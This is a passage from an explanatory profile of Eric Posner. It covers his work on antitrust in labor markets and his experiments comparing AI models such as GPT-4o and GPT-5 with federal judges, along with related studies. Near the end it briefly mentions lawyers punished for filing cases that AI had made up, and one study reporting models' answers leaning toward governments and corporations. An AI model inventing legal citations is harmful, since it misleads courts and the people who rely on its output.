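Naidu and colleagues searched court decisions since 2000 and found 1,736 antitrust cases that mentioned a "product market" and only 122 that mentioned a "labor market". In his book, Posner called this the "litigation gap". He attributed it partly to economists' assumption that labor markets were competitive and to lawmakers' reliance on unions and employment law to protect workers, though both had weakened.

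Workers also face practical obstacles to bringing antitrust cases. Few lose enough money to justify paying for a case alone, and they find it hard to sue together. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to let employees of printing-ink companies bring a joint claim over the companies' alleged agreement not to hire one another's staff, because the employees differed too much in skills, pay and prospects. In September 2021, Posner told a House subcommittee in *Testimony on Antitrust and Labor Markets* that workers also fear retaliation, whereas consumers lose nothing by putting their names on a lawsuit. Wages are also harder to observe than prices. Lawyers brought a wage-fixing claim against chicken processors only after signs of wage-fixing appeared in documents from an earlier price-fixing case.

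His testimony also described employers' agreements not to hire one another's staff, known as no-poach agreements. The Justice Department accused Apple, Google and other technology companies of making one, and settled the case in 2010 in return for a promise to stop. The companies' engineers then sued and won more than $400 million. Economists found no-poach clauses in the contracts of 58% of large franchise chains. Such clauses prevented a cook at one McDonald's from moving to a better-paid job at another.

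A noncompete clause binds the worker directly. The sandwich chain Jimmy John's barred its employees from working at any sandwich shop within three miles of any of its restaurants for two years after they left. Courts traditionally allow noncompetes that protect trade secrets or training, but workers who make sandwiches seldom have either.

Posner asked Congress to presume noncompetes anticompetitive, make it easier for workers to sue as a group, and require regulators to check every merger's effect on labor markets. He also wanted the agencies to have more money and to employ labor economists. In *Antitrust Remedies for Labor Market Power*, a blog post about the 2018 article, Posner mentions a shorter paper he wrote with the economist Alan Krueger that called for limits on noncompetes and no-poach agreements.

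He expected antitrust to solve only part of the problem. In *Antitrust-Plus*, Naidu and Posner (2020) argued that workers also need stronger labor regulation, especially where there are many employers and none break the rules, but workers still find it hard to leave. A reviewer at American Compass called the 2021 book pro-worker but complained that its moral core was efficiency rather than fairness or justice.

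### Counsel to the head of the Antitrust Division

Posner joined the Antitrust Division in 2022, nearly thirty years after leaving his first Justice Department job. He was Counsel to the Assistant Attorney General, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden. He advised Kanter but did not decide which cases to bring.

The date he left the Justice Department is uncertain. Monnay (2024), in the Bloomberg Law report *Former Antitrust Adviser to DOJ's Kanter Returns to Boutique*, says he arrived in February 2022 and left in February 2023, but also says he served for "nearly two years". MoloLamken's biography of him gives only "from 2022 to 2023", which fits either version. If he left in February 2023, he was no longer there for some of the events below.

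The division had announced in 2016 that it would treat wage-fixing and no-poach agreements as crimes, and filed its first charges in 2020. The cases reached trial soon after Posner arrived, and most went badly for the government. In April 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the owner of a physical-therapy staffing company of wage-fixing, although he had written to competitors about "lowering PTA rates to $45", the pay of physical therapist assistants. The jury convicted him only of obstructing the investigation. The same month, a Colorado jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive of no-poach charges. The judge had told the jury that prosecutors must prove the defendants meant to divide up the market for workers, which is harder than proving they made an agreement.

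The division had a small first success in a criminal labor case in October 2022, when a nurse-staffing company pleaded guilty and paid $134,000 in fines and restitution. In 2023 a jury in Maine acquitted four home-care managers. A judge in Connecticut then threw out the case against six aerospace managers before it reached a jury, because their agreement had so many exceptions that engineers kept changing employers. *Antitrust at Work* (Roberti, Raut and Buckman, 2025), a survey of these cases by practising lawyers, describes the judge's decision as almost unprecedented.

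The division did better in civil cases. In 2022 it persuaded a court to stop Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster, arguing mainly that authors of likely bestsellers would receive lower advances. Prager calls the case the first American merger case won primarily on harm to a labor market. The division also settled with poultry companies accused of sharing wage information.

In December 2023 the division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust, issued new Merger Guidelines. Merger guidelines had existed for more than fifty years, but these were the first to mention labor markets. Guideline 10 commits the agencies to examining whether a merger of competing buyers may reduce competition for workers. Under the new thresholds, they look closely at a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

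These steps match what Posner had recommended, but the match does not show that he was responsible for them. Lawdragon's *MoloLamken Welcomes Back Eric Posner* (2024), which reproduces his law firm's announcement, says he "advised on" prominent investigations and cases but names none. At a panel in January 2024, summarised in Bates White's *Labor Markets in Antitrust Merger Reviews* (2024), he argued that the thresholds should be lower for labor than for products because changing jobs is costly, a point the guidelines also make.

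After leaving the government, Posner returned to teaching at Chicago. In early 2024 he also became part-time counsel at MoloLamken, a trial law firm where he had worked for almost four years before his government post. He told Monnay that he wanted to help the firm bring more antitrust cases, "particularly on behalf of workers".

### The dispute with Richard Epstein

Richard Epstein, a libertarian legal scholar and Chicago colleague, had a more basic disagreement with Posner, which they argued in a New York University law journal in 2022. Epstein thought unions threatened competition more than employers did. He saw the dispute as part of a larger fight over the older Chicago approach to antitrust, which he associated with Robert Bork and Posner's father.

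In *Antitrust Overreach in Labor Markets*, Epstein argued that most people can work for many kinds of employer, so labor markets are much broader than the product markets in which those employers sell. He made an exception for some hospitals. He also argued that if employers were holding down pay and hiring, there should be a pool of idle workers. In 2021 he instead saw record resignations, signing bonuses, and teachers leaving for better-paid jobs in software and sales.

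The shortages are weaker evidence than they look, because an employer with power over wages can also complain of a shortage for years. In the earlier example, the employer pays $20 for work worth $25 and would hire more people at $20, but it leaves jobs unfilled because it doesn't want to raise everyone's pay. The case of the teachers supports Epstein better, because it shows that a market defined by occupation can leave out real alternatives.

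Prager's review partly supports him. Shipping clerks and logisticians, for instance, often move between the two jobs, although official statistics place them in different broad groups. But market definitions can also be too broad. Professors of French and of Hindi share a single code, and a large commuting zone can include jobs that nobody at the far end would travel to. On balance, she thinks labor markets are narrower than researchers usually assume.

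Epstein and Posner also disagreed about noncompetes. In a reply that Epstein quotes, Posner argued that clauses no court would enforce still frighten low-paid workers, who can't afford a lawyer to tell them the clauses are unenforceable. Epstein answered that a new employer would pay for the defence, and that Jimmy John's had backed down when the Illinois attorney general sued. However, a rival sandwich shop gains very little from hiring one more sandwich maker, so even a small risk of legal costs could deter it. State officials can stop the clauses they hear about, but they have nothing to investigate when a worker never applies for the other job.

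Posner later answered a wider group of sceptics, including those who think antitrust exists only to protect consumers. The Regulatory Review's *Dissolving Skepticism About the New Labor Antitrust* summarises his case. He argued that Bork's "consumer welfare" standard stated a goal for the law and did not limit its protection to consumers. He cited a federal appeals court decision against McDonald's, which held that selling more burgers could not justify underpaying the workers who made them.

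### How strong is the evidence?

In October 2024 the FTC dropped a plan to make merging companies report on their workforces. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak called it "a solution in search of a nonexistent problem". Posner replied in the online magazine ProMarket that thousands of labor markets were highly concentrated by the usual legal standards, and that the main studies of mergers between large local employers had found lower wages. Manne and Albrecht responded in December.

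Manne and Albrecht asked what "thousands" meant when the studies covered 100,000 labor markets or more. Counting workers gives a better answer than counting markets. According to Prager, a study of job advertisements found that 60% of markets were above the old threshold of 2,500 but had only 16% of workers, because the concentrated markets are mostly small. Manne and Albrecht cite a government study, based on employment records, that found about 15% of private-sector workers in highly concentrated markets. They also noted that other employment data show much lower average concentration, and that one study found local concentration had fallen since 1976. About one worker in seven is a great many people, but most workers are in markets where a merger is unlikely to matter much.

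The two sides also disagreed about Prager and Matthew Schmitt's study of hospital mergers. After the quarter of mergers that raised concentration most, yearly wage growth for nurses and other skilled hospital staff slowed by 1 to 2 percentage points, or about a quarter. The study found no effect from smaller increases in concentration, or from any of the mergers on workers who could easily take jobs outside hospitals. Posner thought this confirmed the theory, which predicts harm only where workers have few alternatives. Manne and Albrecht thought the findings were too narrow to justify demanding labor data from every merging company, when regulators investigate fewer than 2% of reported deals in depth. By the FTC's estimate, the proposed form would have cost companies $350 million a year.

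The evidence supports Posner's view that such mergers can harm workers. Prager's review covers her own study among others, and she thanks Posner for his comments on the review. She cites a newer economy-wide study by David Arnold, which finds that mergers that greatly increase concentration cut earnings by more than 2%. She also reports that secret agreements among employers have typically lowered pay by 5% to 15%, though only a few studies have measured this.

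The critics are more convincing about how much antitrust enforcement could raise wages. Arnold concluded that lax merger review was not a major cause of stagnant wages. Nobody knows how many mergers would harm workers without also raising prices, and regulators need to know that before deciding how much effort to spend looking for them. Manne and Albrecht also quoted a 2021 article in which Naidu and Posner wrote that antitrust was likely to play "only a partial role", because much of employers' power comes from the ordinary difficulty of changing jobs. Prager agrees that regulators can't act on that difficulty by itself. The 13% loss in the 2018 article is an estimate of the total harm from employers' power, most of which merger review and cartel cases would leave in place.

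### Labor enforcement going into 2026

Antitrust enforcement in labor markets continued after Trump returned to office. His administration kept the 2023 Merger Guidelines, and Posner called this continuity unexpected in a later article, *Antitrust from Trump to Biden to Trump*. In 2025 the FTC set up a task force on labor markets, whose subjects included noncompetes. That April, the Justice Department won its first jury conviction for wage-fixing, against Eduardo Lopez, who had conspired to hold down the pay of home-care nurses in Nevada.

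Other parts of the programme failed. The FTC banned most noncompetes in 2024, but a Texas court struck the rule down before it took effect, and the commission's new leaders said they would not enforce it. The agencies also still do far more about prices than about pay. Prager counts seven federal actions with a labor element from 2020 to 2024, up from one in 2010 to 2014, while the two agencies bring 25 to 30 merger cases in a typical year. Companies still do not have to provide information about their workers on the form they file before a merger, so regulators must find out for themselves which deals threaten pay.

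## Experiments comparing AI models with federal judges

In *Radical Markets*, Posner wrote about AI mainly as a use for people's data, which he thought companies should pay for. In 2025 he began testing AI as a decision-maker. He and Shivam Saran, also of the University of Chicago Law School, gave AI models two simulated cases that other researchers had already given to federal judges.

### Formalism and legal realism

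A formalist judge decides a case by applying only the stated legal rule. Legal realists, whose movement began in the early twentieth century, hold that judges' decisions also depend on sympathy, policy and circumstance. If a statute caps damages at $250,000 and an injured driver has lost $1 million, a formalist judge awards $250,000, but a realist expects some judges to look for a way around the cap.

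Realists often add that the law gives no clear answer in many cases, so something other than the law must decide them. *Law and Behavior* (2014), a *Harvard Law Review* review of a book on federal judges by Richard Posner, Lee Epstein and William Landes, calls this the "indeterminacy thesis". Eric Posner had spent much of his career doubting that law restrains presidents and states, and the experiments raise a similar doubt about judges.

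Published opinions can't resolve the dispute, because judges give legal reasons for their decisions regardless of what influenced them. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can give many judges the same case, change one feature at random, and check whether the decisions change with it.

### The war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. They wrote four versions of the case, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision or counted against it. Each judge saw one version and decided whether to affirm.

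This two-by-two design uses every decision in two comparisons. The researchers first compare the 15 or 16 judges who saw the sympathetic defendant with those who saw the unsympathetic one, then regroup the same 31 judges by precedent. Because chance determined which version each judge saw, a large gap in either comparison suggests that the feature being compared caused it.

Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while their affirmance rates differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. If that figure means percentage points, the difference is about seven judges per group. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

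With groups this small, chance could shift such a gap by as much as 35 points in either direction. The true effect of sympathy might therefore be much smaller than 45 points, and the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of precedent. A missed effect of precedent is less likely given a larger study, *Judges in the Lab*, in which Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and also found no effect of precedent.

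*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares the 31 judges with 91 students at elite American law schools who decided the same case. Unlike the judges, the students were strongly influenced by precedent and not by sympathy. The two groups also consulted the documents differently and wrote different kinds of reasons for their decisions.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. It responded like the students: precedent strongly affected its decisions, and sympathy did not. They then reworded the instructions in several ways to make it decide more like the judges. They reported "little success" in January 2025 and changed this to "no success" in their October revision. They concluded that GPT-4o was "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

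That conclusion depends partly on how much weight the precedent deserved. Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately made it weak, and courts can often lawfully depart from a weak precedent. The judges who disregarded it may therefore have followed the law, and GPT-4o may have relied on it too heavily. The judges' response to sympathy is harder to defend legally, because the researchers chose personal details that had no bearing on the appeal.

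### The car accident

For their second comparison, Posner and Saran chose a more ordinary case with a more definite answer. When an accident involves people from another state, a court must decide which state's law applies. American courts once followed a simple rule and applied the law of the place where the accident happened. Since the 1960s many have instead used a standard and applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Judges applying a standard must weigh several facts, rather than the one or two that settle the matter under a rule.

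Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. They gave each of 61 federal judges 50 minutes and realistic documents about a car accident. Some judges sat in Wyoming, which keeps the old choice-of-law rule, and others in South Dakota, which uses the standard. The accident took place in Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other of those two states. The rule and the standard therefore pointed to different states' laws. The choice of law affected the damages available because only one of the two states capped them.

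Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. That made eight versions, and seven or eight judges read each one. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. In their 2021 draft, they had described the evidence on rules as stronger and noted that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require the cap.

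Sympathy made no detectable difference this time. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, the two researchers reported some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. They also found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the old rule.

Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, and published the results in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges did somewhat better under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also made no errors, but some other models did. Posner and Saran inferred that models were moving towards error-free formalism as they improved. OpenAI and Google have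 since released newer models.

### Error or good judgment?

The judges' score of 52% could reflect either guessing or fixed habits, since both would score about 50% when the choice is between two states' laws. A judge who always awarded full compensation would be right in half the versions, because the cap applied in the other half. One who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both habits.

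Posner and Saran followed the original study in counting any departure from the law as an error, but they cautioned that some departures might reflect legitimate discretion. They left open whether the models were becoming better or worse than human judges. The argument for discretion is strongest in South Dakota, which uses a standard that invites judges to weigh considerations for themselves. A judge there could sensibly give great weight to the place of the accident because it is easy to establish and hard to dispute.

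The defense of judges who depart from the rule is much weaker in Wyoming, where the rule left them little to weigh. A judge who avoided the cap there may have thought it unfair to an injured person, but the defendant was also entitled to rely on it. Compassion for particular people doesn't explain the departures either, since the judges treated sympathetic and unsympathetic parties alike. Any wisdom in their decisions would have to lie in a general preference for compensating victims, and legislatures adopt caps to limit that preference.

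The judges also worked under unusual conditions. A federal judge deciding a choice-of-law question normally has clerks to research it and lawyers to argue it, and can take longer than 50 minutes. Mistakes in the experiment cost nobody any money, and no higher court would correct them. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often real courts get such questions wrong.

GPT-5's perfect score covers only four different legal problems, all about one accident, because the eight versions also vary sympathy, which is legally irrelevant. Running the model many times shows that it answers these problems reliably, but doesn't test it on others. Klerman and Spamann had also circulated their study by January 2021, so GPT-5's training data may have included a discussion of the correct answers. Training on published results is less likely to explain GPT-4o's formalism in the first experiment, because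 the published article reported that judges did the opposite.

Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to tell us much about courts. By that measure, the two original studies are among the better ones, but they still leave out most of what makes a case hard, such as witnesses who may be lying, facts that nobody has organised and legal questions that no earlier court has answered. Posner and Saran's results are therefore good evidence that a model can apply a known rule to settled facts, but little evidence of how it would handle those difficulties.

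### Results from other researchers

Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir ran a much larger test with different cases. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir 2026) compared three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments used short written scenarios and produced about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, which is consistent with Posner and Saran's findings.

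Katz and Zamir also told the models to decide according to justice. The models then disregarded the legal rules, whereas people balanced the rules against fairness. A court that used such a model would therefore determine much of the outcome by how it wrote the instructions.

The studies seem to conflict on two points. First, Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, while Katz and Zamir found that providing precedents made little difference. One possible reason is that a precedent adds little when a scenario already states a clear rule, whereas it was a large part of the legal argument in the war crimes appeal. Second, Katz and Zamir made their models somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people, by asking them to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict what a judge would decide. Their study included thousands of decisions, so it could detect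 shifts too small for a smaller experiment to find.

The same rigidity appears outside courtrooms. In *AI and the Law*, a description of his research, Katz reports that people sometimes give up contractual rights, or even share a loss, when the other side is in real trouble. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right.

Models can still respond to who a defendant is. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views, and collected 432,000 decisions on controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants from opposite backgrounds and more lenient towards those like themselves. This doesn't contradict *Judge AI*, because Wu's models were imitating particular kinds of people, but it means that a model's indifference to a defendant's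 character depends on the role it is given.

In several studies, models have varied less than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude models and 123 retired judges gave for two fictional crimes, a rape and an assault. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Defendants who have committed the same crime would ordinarily welcome that consistency, because their sentences would depend less on which judge they were assigned.

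A model's consistency is less attractive if its answers are biased. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts apply constantly. The models' typical answers often fell within the range of people's answers, but the models' answers varied much less and seemed to favour governments and corporations. Judges with different leanings partly offset one another across a court system, but if every court used the same model, a slight lean towards corporations would affect every case in the same direction.

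### The Ryerson Lecture

Posner brought the experiments together in his Ryerson Lecture on 16 April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he granted that models are very good at finding patterns across similar cases and write opinions that can be hard to distinguish from a judge's. He still doubted that they would replace judges. He noted that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

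The comparison with students is less damaging than it sounds. People don't want students as judges partly because students know less law and make more mistakes, but GPT-5 made no mistakes in the car accident case. The remaining objection is that students lack experience of how rules work in practice. Posner has also found models capable at grading, another task that depends on professional judgment. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, he reports that ChatGPT's grades correlated highly with his own. However, law exams mostly reward careful application of rules, which is the skill that models and students share.

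Posner gave three reasons why replacing judges would be difficult. The first was that a model can produce a plausible legal argument for its decision, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations". That is a serious problem for a losing party who wants to know why she lost. Judges have the same problem, since their written reasons in the war crimes experiment left out the defendant's character, which seems to have influenced them more than anything they mentioned. With a model, at least, anyone who has access can change a single fact, run the case again and see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a judge who has already decided.

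He also argued that judges belong to an "enormously complex institutional structure". Trial judges know that a higher court may reverse them, courts in different places respond to one another, and all of them feel political and social pressure. An experiment in which one judge or one model makes one decision leaves all this out. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) also argues that interpreting the law legitimately takes more than producing suitable words, and that supporters of AI interpretation have not explained what else is needed. Accuracy doesn't answer this objection about authority, because a private citizen who applied Wyoming's rule perfectly would still have no power to decide a case there.

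The institutional argument is weaker for arbitration, where the parties agree in advance to accept a private decision-maker. Posner expected AI to be adopted there first, and pointed to a platform developed by the American Arbitration Association. Such systems could make decisions much cheaper and faster, including in disputes over a few thousand dollars that might otherwise never get a hearing.

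He called his last reason the "paradox of the official story". Judges publicly justify their decisions with rules and precedents, but other influences also shape those decisions. Posner argued that because models learn law from the published opinions, they learn the justifications without the practice behind them. This would explain why GPT-4o resembled law students, who learn from the same opinions.

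Posner's explanation that the models' formalism comes from their training is probably incomplete. Models also train on journalism, history and academic writing, including decades of realist work on what influences judges. Katz and Zamir's models became a little less formalist when asked to predict judges' decisions instead of deciding the cases themselves, which suggests that they had learned something about the difference. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5 and three other models to predict every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, though the usual measures overstated their performance. Instructions to follow the law may therefore account for much of the formalism.

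Even if a model fully understood judges' real motives, its designers would have to decide whether it should act on them. If they told it to be lenient to likeable defendants, they would be openly adopting a practice that judges don't admit to and few courts could defend. If they told it to ignore such motives, it would decide cases in the formalist way that Posner distrusts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran had already suggested that whether the model judged better or worse might depend less on progress in AI than on questions that legal philosophers have failed to settle for centuries.

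Posner's preference for human judges is clearest in close cases, where the law could support either side. He said he would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it" in those cases. A person who makes the choice can be questioned and criticised for it, and other judges can disagree in later cases.

He expected judges to use AI more and more without always admitting it. Surveys suggest that most federal judges already use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School. One appeals judge openly described asking a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Lawyers have been less careful, and courts have punished some for filing papers that cited cases AI had made up.

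Judges' private use of AI models weakens the safeguard that Posner wants from human decision-makers. Lawyers can challenge a model's answer if the judge discloses it, as the judge in the trampoline case did. If a judge adopts the model's view of a close question without saying so, the parties will see a human decision and cannot dispute the model's advice.
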